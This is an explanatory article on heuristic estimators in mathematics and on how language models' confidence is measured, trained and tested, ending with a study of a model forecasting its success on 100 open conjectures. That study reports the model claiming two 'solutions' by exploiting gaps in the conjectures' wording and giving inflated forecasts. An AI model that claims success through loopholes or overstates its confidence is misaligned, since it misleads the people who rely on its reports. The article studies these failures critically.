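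An argument that identifies such a relation should change the estimate. If a circuit outputs 1 only when ten apparently unrelated bits are all 1, the estimated probability of a 1 should be about 1 in 1,024. If a second argument shows that two of the ten bits are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1 in 512.

### Negative squares and cherry-picked arguments

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, has all of them except respect for proofs. It tracks averages and selected correlations through a calculation and treats all other correlations as zero.

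Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. If the method does not track the covariance of X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative average. X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for their covariance changes the estimate to 0.42, which is possible. Christiano and colleagues could repair simple cases like this one but could not do so efficiently in general.

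Valid proofs can also make an estimate worse, depending on which ones the estimator is shown. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value, so that the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error. Anyone who knows the three values can mislead the estimator by showing it only the proofs that move the estimate away from the true sum.

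A heuristic estimator can go wrong even when it hears arguments from both sides. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite sum whose terms get smaller, in which a third of the terms are positive and the rest are negative but half as large. The sum is almost certainly finite. Suppose two debaters take turns calculating terms, one choosing positive terms and the other negative ones. Each positive term raises the estimate more than a negative one lowers it, so the estimate grows without limit. To correct for this, the estimator would need beliefs about how the debaters chose their arguments, which the definition doesn't include. Christiano and colleagues think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities, and write that a subtler version affecting all quantities would call the whole project into question.

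### Predicting one's own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, further propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without information about the digits, the estimator gives each an expected value of 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

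Under the iterated estimation property, if the estimator's estimate is 90 before it sees any proof, it should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90 too. If it expected 91, its estimate should already be 91. A stronger property, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate it makes from the arguments it has should help it predict the error in another estimate.

Both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which makes them awkward guides to building an estimator. A program might satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that detects questions about its own later estimates and returns its present estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test, which requires that the estimator's errors average zero over a stated collection of problems and not correlate with certain easily computed predictors.

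This test had problems in both cases they studied. For the expected product of correlated Gaussian variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. For the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries, they found an estimator that passed the test but sometimes gave negative answers for matrices whose entries were all positive. They concluded that the external approach was unlikely to succeed.

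### Estimating the average output of a neural network

Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. People usually estimate a network's behaviour by running it on many sample inputs, but these may miss rare failures. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift that year to the more concrete goal of predicting networks' outputs better than random sampling does.

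In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieve this for a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers and applies a simple function to each sum. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, fix them, and estimate the network's average output over random Gaussian inputs.

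Wu and colleagues use a more careful form of cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution: the first are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are all zero for a Gaussian. The method calculates cumulants layer by layer up to a chosen order and ignores most of the higher ones. They had to treat relations between a number and itself separately, because these do not weaken as the network gets wider. When they left out this and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank with width.

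In networks with 256 numbers per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, sampling needs more computation than the method by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes that the function applied in each layer is a polynomial.

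The new method also beats sampling on rare events. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero for an event rarer than 1 in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

These results show that analysing a calculation can beat running it on examples, but only for networks with random weights. Training creates relations among the weights, which an independence assumption overlooks. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. They conjecture that some method of analysis can match any estimation procedure if the method also has access to the process that produced the weights. If they are right, it should be possible,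 for example, to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

### An estimate for the digit of pi

Christiano and colleagues assign each of the ten possible values of a digit of a square root probability 0.1 without further information. The same estimate is natural for pi, and it gives probability 0.5 to D, the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd. Arguments can then change this probability. If a partial calculation showed only that the digit was 5, 6 or 7, it would rise to 2/3, and a complete calculation would make it 1 or 0.

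The 0.1 comes from treating the ten digits alike, not from the presumption of independence. The estimate for Goldbach's conjecture likewise took the density of primes from a theorem. Independence matters when there are many claims. Among ten thousand remote digits, the expected number of odd ones is 5,000, and independence gives a standard deviation of 50. Unlike Hacking's and Garber's rules, this method does not allow different credences for different digits without an argument that distinguishes them.

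A logical inductor need only approach such credences in the long run, whereas this method gives an estimate for D now. According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor also would not automatically become more confident of the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it. It would learn to give weight to such arguments after their predictions had proved accurate, which is also why mathematicians trust them.

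That record is hard to measure without an accepted definition of a good heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments and did not test how often equally persuasive arguments support false claims.

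Christiano and colleagues also do not expect a proof of reliability. One modest requirement is that arguments should never lower the probability of a true statement to 0 in a way that no further argument could undo. Proving that an interesting estimator meets this requirement would mean showing that no statement about all the whole numbers is true by sheer coincidence. They do not know what techniques could show this for even a single statement.

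## How language models express confidence, and how it is tested

It is hard to check how often mathematicians' heuristic arguments turn out to be right. A language model's confidence is easier to check, because researchers can ask the model thousands of questions with known answers and compare its confidence with its results. The confidence usually comes from one of three sources:

- *Token probabilities.* A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If its answer to a multiple-choice question is the letter C, the probability of that token can serve as the confidence in C.
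- *A stated percentage.* The prompt asks for a number along with the answer, and the model writes, for example, "85%".
- *Agreement.* Researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 40 of 50 answers are the same, the confidence in that answer is 80%.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80–90%. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the proportion of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

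AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every correct answer received a higher confidence than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the confidences are assigned at random.

Suppose a model answers ten questions:

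| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two groups are equally large, so the ECE is 0.15. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

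A second model gets the same six questions right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, like the forecaster who always stated the base rate. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5. The first model has a slightly better Brier score, at 0.225 against 0.24.

### Token probabilities on mathematical problems

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five small open models on three sets of mathematical problems. They compared the average probability of the tokens in the final answer with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. The answer tokens were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, because an answer can have a probability close to 1 given the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is wrong. Averaging over the whole response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations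 of model and problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it reduced the ECE from 0.166 to 0.053. Average probabilities tended to drift upwards during correct responses and downwards during wrong ones, and no single token made the difference.

The improvement is less impressive on harder problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of GSM8K but only 35% of GSMHard, where averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave an ECE of 0.457. An average token probability of about 0.8 on both sets would produce roughly these results. The low ECE on GSM8K may therefore arise partly because the model's accuracy on that set happens to be close to the usual size of token probabilities.

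Two other methods did better on GSMHard. The first is to ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", which gave an ECE of 0.333. The second is to repeat the final calculation with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the predictions vary. This gave an ECE of 0.152, but it requires several runs and separate tuning for each model and problem set.

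Researchers can also correct a model's raw confidences if they have the correct answers to some problems. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces each raw confidence with an estimate of how often answers given with that confidence are correct, while ensuring that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower estimate. This reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 solved examples were often enough. But when Ma and colleagues fitted the correction on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose by 0.189. This is a serious limitation for unproved mathematics, because the correction has to be fitted on problems that people have already solved, which may be easier.

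### Why agreement can be calibrated without special training

Token probabilities are also hard to use for longer answers because the same answer can take many forms. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability among them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that answer. In over 650 experiments, base models, which are trained only to predict the next token in existing text, were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. This was true for both mathematics and trivia, and even for very small models.

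Nakkiran and colleagues explain this as a by-product of ordinary training:

1. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the frequencies.
2. Suppose that on some type of question a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. If we consider only whether that meaning is right, its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Moving to 60% would reduce this to 0.673.
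3. Training should find such an improvement if it is easy to learn.
4. The model has to begin the adjustment with its first token. It must therefore be able to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the possible meanings.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the kind in step 2 would reduce its penalty. They prove only weaker versions of steps 3 and 4, and also rely on experiments. The argument resembles the one for logical inductors, whose errors cannot form a lasting pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

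The explanation also implies that calibration should fail when a model cannot predict its answer at the start, which may happen if it writes out its reasoning before answering. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematical problems were badly calibrated, and mostly underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, though many samples gave a different answer.

Later training that rewards good answers, instead of penalising improbable text, gives no reason to expect calibration. In one comparison of three related models, the base model and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between responses. The strongest mathematical systems combine long reasoning with training on rewards, so the theory does not imply that they are calibrated. Agreement between sampled answers can also mislead, however many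 samples are taken, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

### Stated confidence and difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, studied the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to particular analyses. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

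One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for that guess, so researchers can check each stated probability without averaging over many questions. No such table could exist for claims about the digits of pi, because each is either true or false.

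| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models designed to reason before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others.

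Because of this effect, a single figure for a model's overconfidence is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. Results for newer models support this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested many models on the same questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article, gives February 2026 results for the very difficult exam of that name.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
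|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| ConfidenceBench | GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| ConfidenceBench | One human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 0.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 0.50 |

The exam's calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than the ECE does. This explains at most part of the difference for Claude Opus 4.6, because no gap can be larger than 1, so a root mean square of 0.46 implies an ECE of at least 0.21 on the same groups of answers. Gemini's error is close to the 0.54 it would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the apparent overconfidence. According to the article, an investigation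 by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in mathematical proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13 although it got only 41% right. GPT-5.2 was most reliable at its highest confidence level, where its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.008. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far worse at high confidence in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering. Of the 123 answers reported with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 21 were wrong, while their average confidence of 98.5% implies about two mistakes. If a model's high confidence is reliable on one kind of task, that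 is therefore only weak evidence that it will be reliable on another.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, stresses the importance of calibration but ranks models by accuracy, so a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one. Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who trains or selects models by such scores will favour those that always answer.

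A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer that is right with probability p then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Following this policy requires calibrated confidence, because a model that overestimates its chances will still answer too often.

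Another option is to leave unanswered questions out of the score, as ConfidenceBench does, but a model can then improve its results by declining hard questions. GPT-5 Nano gave 488 answers and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 600, so their Brier scores may not cover equally difficult questions.

### Training with a scoring rule

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward for a stated confidence q be 1 − (q − c)². This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so the true probability earns the highest average reward. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average rewards are:

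| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

With this reward alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Developers therefore add a point for a correct answer. If the answer is correct with probability p and the model states p, its average total reward is p + 1 − p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + p². The total is highest when the model is accurate and its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

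In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) apply this method twice in each response. The model states one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The first should estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. Finlay and colleagues had to train the first confidence alone for a while, because its reward varied little between attempts at the same problem and the other rewards outweighed it.

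The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems with numerical answers. The "best single-confidence method" is the one with the lowest ECE among methods that prompt for confidence only once.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% |
| Best single-confidence method | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% |
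| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but made its stated confidence almost uninformative. This fits the argument about grading, though the experiment did not let the model abstain. The figures for CALIBER probably overstate its performance slightly, because Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of training to report using the same problems on which they measured performance. They did the same for the rival methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

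Results from a larger model show why ECE should not be used alone. With one of the other methods, the model's ECE was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was only 0.508. Like the second model in the ten-question example, it had learned to give nearly every answer the same confidence.

CALIBER also improved calibration on subjects outside its training, but not always enough to be useful. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 5% correctly. CALIBER's ECE there was 0.296, much lower than the other methods' 0.464 or more, but still a large average gap between confidence and accuracy.

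### Consistency tests

Unlike all these measures, consistency tests do not require known answers. Researchers ask a model for the probabilities of logically related claims and check whether they violate the probability axioms. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such checks to forecasts of future events. One check requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, and two others are the same as Weatherson's axioms P2 and P3.

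Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, as in a Dutch book. They used a market rule that makes mistakes near 0 and 1 especially expensive. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation guarantee a profit of about 1 cent, while 0.98 and 0.12, which have the same sum, guarantee about 4.5 cents. The probabilities from OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, allowed a profit of at least 1 cent on more than half of the negation pairs.

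Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation varied with the check and the source of the questions. For a check on conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. It reduced contradictions of that kind but did not reliably reduce others or make the forecasts more accurate.

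A later paper, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), measures all the contradictions in a set of forecasts together by calculating the largest profit a trader can guarantee per dollar staked. In one example, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a share price return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The trader buys a third of a one-dollar bet on each range and sells a third of a one-dollar bet on the two combined. He pays 26.1 cents and receives 27.2, and the payouts cancel, so he keeps 1.1 cents whatever happens.

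Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 14 related questions about the next day's return. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B suggested that its contradictions were not mainly random. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging the repetitions helped little. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt made the contradictions worse. They almost disappeared when the model gave all 14 probabilities in response to a single prompt. In the main experiment, the model answered each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers. A trader who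 sees all 14 answers therefore has a kind of advantage that Hacking did not allow his bookmaker.

Researchers are now trying to use such measurements in training. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes a penalty for incoherence and reports earlier work in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on limited Dutch books. Such penalties need to be combined with a reward for accuracy, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

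A consistent model can also be confidently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. A model that gives 0.95 to a true claim and 0.10 to its negation is inconsistent but nearly right. Its total squared error is 0.0125, while a consistent model that gives 0.5 to each has an error of 0.5. The accuracy argument for coherence implies that some consistent pair would be more accurate whether the claim was true or false. Here 0.925 and 0.075 is such a pair, but it reduces the error by only 0.00125.

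In mathematics, whether a consistency test also checks accuracy depends on which logical relations it includes. If the test covers only the digit claim D and its negation, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 pass whatever the digit is. If it also includes the axioms of arithmetic and every step of the calculation, a model that assigns the axioms probability 1 can pass only with the correct answer. But writing that test requires calculating the digit first, and for an open conjecture nobody yet has the corresponding proof.

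## A language model forecasts its success on 100 open conjectures

Researchers can test a model's forecasts on conjectures whose answers are unknown by asking whether it will settle each one, letting it try, and comparing the forecast with the result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* The conjectures came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The team included specialists in the field who could judge the solutions.

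On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 open conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were meant to be relatively unknown, and half somewhat known among specialists. The model gave each a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. Instances of the model worked on all 100 problems until 1 September, with access to the web and calculation software. A claimed solution counted only after a separate instance had checked it.

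### From 100 problems to 87

Eight of the problems already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of them while preparing the list, and people had solved the other six. The list marked three as solved, each with a forecast of 0.99, but wrongly marked the other five as open. Removing all eight leaves 92 problems.

The model then gave correct answers to 11 of the 92, but two of these only exploited gaps in the wording. One of the two conjectures said that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions satisfy a particular equation whenever a parameter *a* lies outside a given range. The list did not exclude *a* = 0, where the equation reduces to 0 = 0 and every function satisfies it, so the model "refuted" the conjecture with the function ½(x² + y²) + x⁴. Khaitan and colleagues removed both problems, along with three others that did not ask a clear true-or-false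 question. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. Other people solved three more after the forecasts, and these three count as failures for the model. The other 75 stayed open.

The exclusions make little difference to the main result. The average forecast is about 0.5 too high even with all 100 problems included and 13 counted as solved.

Gaps in a conjecture's wording are a common problem in such tests. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. Some of the counterexamples the models proposed were as simple as a graph with a single vertex, a case the conjecture was probably never meant to include.

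### What the Lean certificates check

Each of the nine solutions has a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These certificates and those for four other problems fill 13 files and about 13,000 lines, with no step left unproved. Lean checks that the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are acceptable and whether the formal statement matches the conjecture.

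The assumptions matter here because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks many concepts from geometric analysis. The certificates for all nine counted solutions assume some geometric facts. Two of them, for example, assume a compactness theorem that Mathlib does not contain. The other four of the 13 certificates are essentially unconditional, but two of these are for answers that exploited gaps in wording, and two are for problems solved before the forecasts.

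One of those earlier solutions is easy to check by hand. The conjecture was that every convex body has a "Gaussian boundary area" below 2. This is a surface area that gives less weight to points far from the centre. For a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8, it is 18 × e^(−1.44) × erf(1.2)⁸ ≈ 2.01, where erf is the error function used in statistics, so the conjecture is false.

Khaitan and colleagues checked that the formal statements matched the conjectures by having one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. The comparison caught two mistakes in earlier drafts. All 13 final versions passed, including the two that relied on gaps in wording, so the comparison did not detect conditions that were already missing from the list.

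The same question arises on a larger scale for a later OpenAI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given that model. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

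| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Proportion solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.103 |

The model's forecasts added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it found nine. If the forecasts had been right and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. The forecasts were too high in every band, so the expected calibration error, 0.513, equals the average forecast minus the success rate. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Forecasting the actual success rate, 0.103, for every problem would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance.

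The forecasts were still somewhat informative. Their AUROC was 0.714, against about 0.5 for random forecasts. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 0.75 chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70.

Forecasts can have a high AUROC and still be badly wrong as probabilities, because AUROC depends only on their order. A student who says "80%" about exercises she solves a third of the time, and "50%" about those she solves one time in twenty, is far too confident but can tell the two kinds apart. The problems with high forecasts often had a mathematical structure that the model could exploit. But the model also overestimated how far a promising first step would go toward a proof. It reduced the problem with the 0.90 forecast to a family of inequalities that it could not prove, and one with a 0.85 forecast to two conditions on the signs of explicit quantities, which it also left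 open.

### What recalibration could repair

The simplest correction subtracts the average excess, 0.513, from every forecast. The Brier score is the square of the average excess plus the variance of the individual excesses, so the correction removes 0.513², or about 0.264, and leaves 0.087. Always forecasting 0.103 already gives 0.093, so nearly all the improvement comes from knowing the overall success rate, and the model's ranking lowers the score by only about another 0.006.

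A more flexible correction replaces each forecast with the success rate in its band. If the single forecast of 0.90 joins the band below it, the new forecasts are about 0.05, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.33, and the Brier score is 0.084. This score is too favourable because the same outcomes supply both the correction and the test. Calculating each problem's new forecast from the other 86 problems raises it to 0.096. Tested the same way, using the overall success rate for every problem scores 0.095, and the simple subtraction scores about 0.089. Nine successes are too few to estimate a separate rate for each band.

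A correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order can turn 0.8 into 0.33, but it cannot identify which third of those problems the model will solve. A model may still be able to make better decisions without a better ranking. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half the tasks offered to it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it accepted about half, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do and its stated probabilities were still too high.

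A correction may also fail on other problems, as Ma and colleagues found when they fitted one on hard word problems and applied it to easier ones. It may go out of date when a newer model changes the success rate. After two attempts with versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 of Jenne and colleagues' 200 conjectures had no proposed solution. The newer GPT-6 Astra Pro, which also saw the earlier attempts, proposed solutions to 17 of those 92.

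### How much the design explains

The model chose the problems itself, so the result is limited evidence about other conjectures. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem, and its forecasts are scattered around 10%. Its forecasts are right on average, but any forecast above 50% is an overestimate. If a study includes only the problems with forecasts above 50%, the model will look very overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that this model's high forecasts were unreliable, but not that it overrates its chances on a typical open conjecture. The high forecasts were still miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster solves about 60% of the problems she rates at 60%, whoever chose them.

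The request also pushed the forecasts up. Once the model had supplied 100 problems rated at 0.50 or more, the average forecast had to be at least 0.50, so at least 0.397 of the excess was unavoidable. The published forecasts suggest that the model had trouble filling the list. Among the 92 problems that were open at the time, it gave exactly 0.50 to 16 of the 46 better-known ones but to only 5 of the 46 lesser-known ones. Its judgment was still poor, because it could have replied that it could not list 100 suitable problems, but it might have given lower forecasts without the 0.50 minimum.

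Models are also overconfident in tests without such a minimum, though less so. Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal, and their average forecasts were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. Their forecasts were lower on the harder of two sets of tasks, but fell by less than their success rates did. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in answers to questions, so the difficulty of open conjectures may explain some of the much larger excess in forecasts about them.

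The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because the nine solutions were not independent. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. The AUROC is 0.718 for all 92 problems, but only about 0.59 when calculated from the published forecasts without those five problems. Khaitan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the problems, keeping related ones together, and obtained a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91. This includes 0.5, so the ranking could be due to chance. The model solved only one of the better-known problems, and it had given that problem the minimum forecast of 0.50.

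Better evidence on ranking would need more problems that the model had not chosen. In the random sample of Jenne and colleagues, an earlier GPT model had rated how feasible each conjecture was to solve. The average rating was 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proposed proof and 0.26 for those that remained unresolved, though the ratings of the two groups overlapped heavily. This difference suggests that models can rank open problems slightly better than chance, but the ratings were not forecasts of the solver's own success, and the proofs were checked only by a language model.

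Unequal effort might also explain part of the ranking. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much work the model did on each problem. If it worked longest on the problems it had rated highly, the forecasts may have contributed to the successes they predicted. Effort affected results in *OEIS Open*, where Adamczewski (2026) asked models to prove or refute open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with every proof written in Lean. The best model settled 30% of 492 conjectures with a limit of $50 each. With a limit of $200, the best score on a random subset of 100 was 44%. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so a forecast of success means little without a stated budget.

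Khaitan and colleagues studied one model in one field, and no replication appears to have been published. A repeat could set a budget for each problem and use a list that others had fixed in advance, such as the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That test accepts only proofs in Lean, so a model may fail it even if it has found a correct argument.

### Believing a conjecture and expecting to settle it

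The model forecast whether it would find a proof or a counterexample, which is different from its credence that the conjecture is true. Before running the calculation, someone with a computer should have a credence of 0.5 in the digit claim D but be almost certain of settling it. Many mathematicians are confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true but have little hope of proving it.

Let t be the model's credence that a conjecture is true, a its chance of finding a proof if it is true, and b its chance of finding a counterexample if it is false. Its forecast should then be

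t × a + (1 − t) × b.

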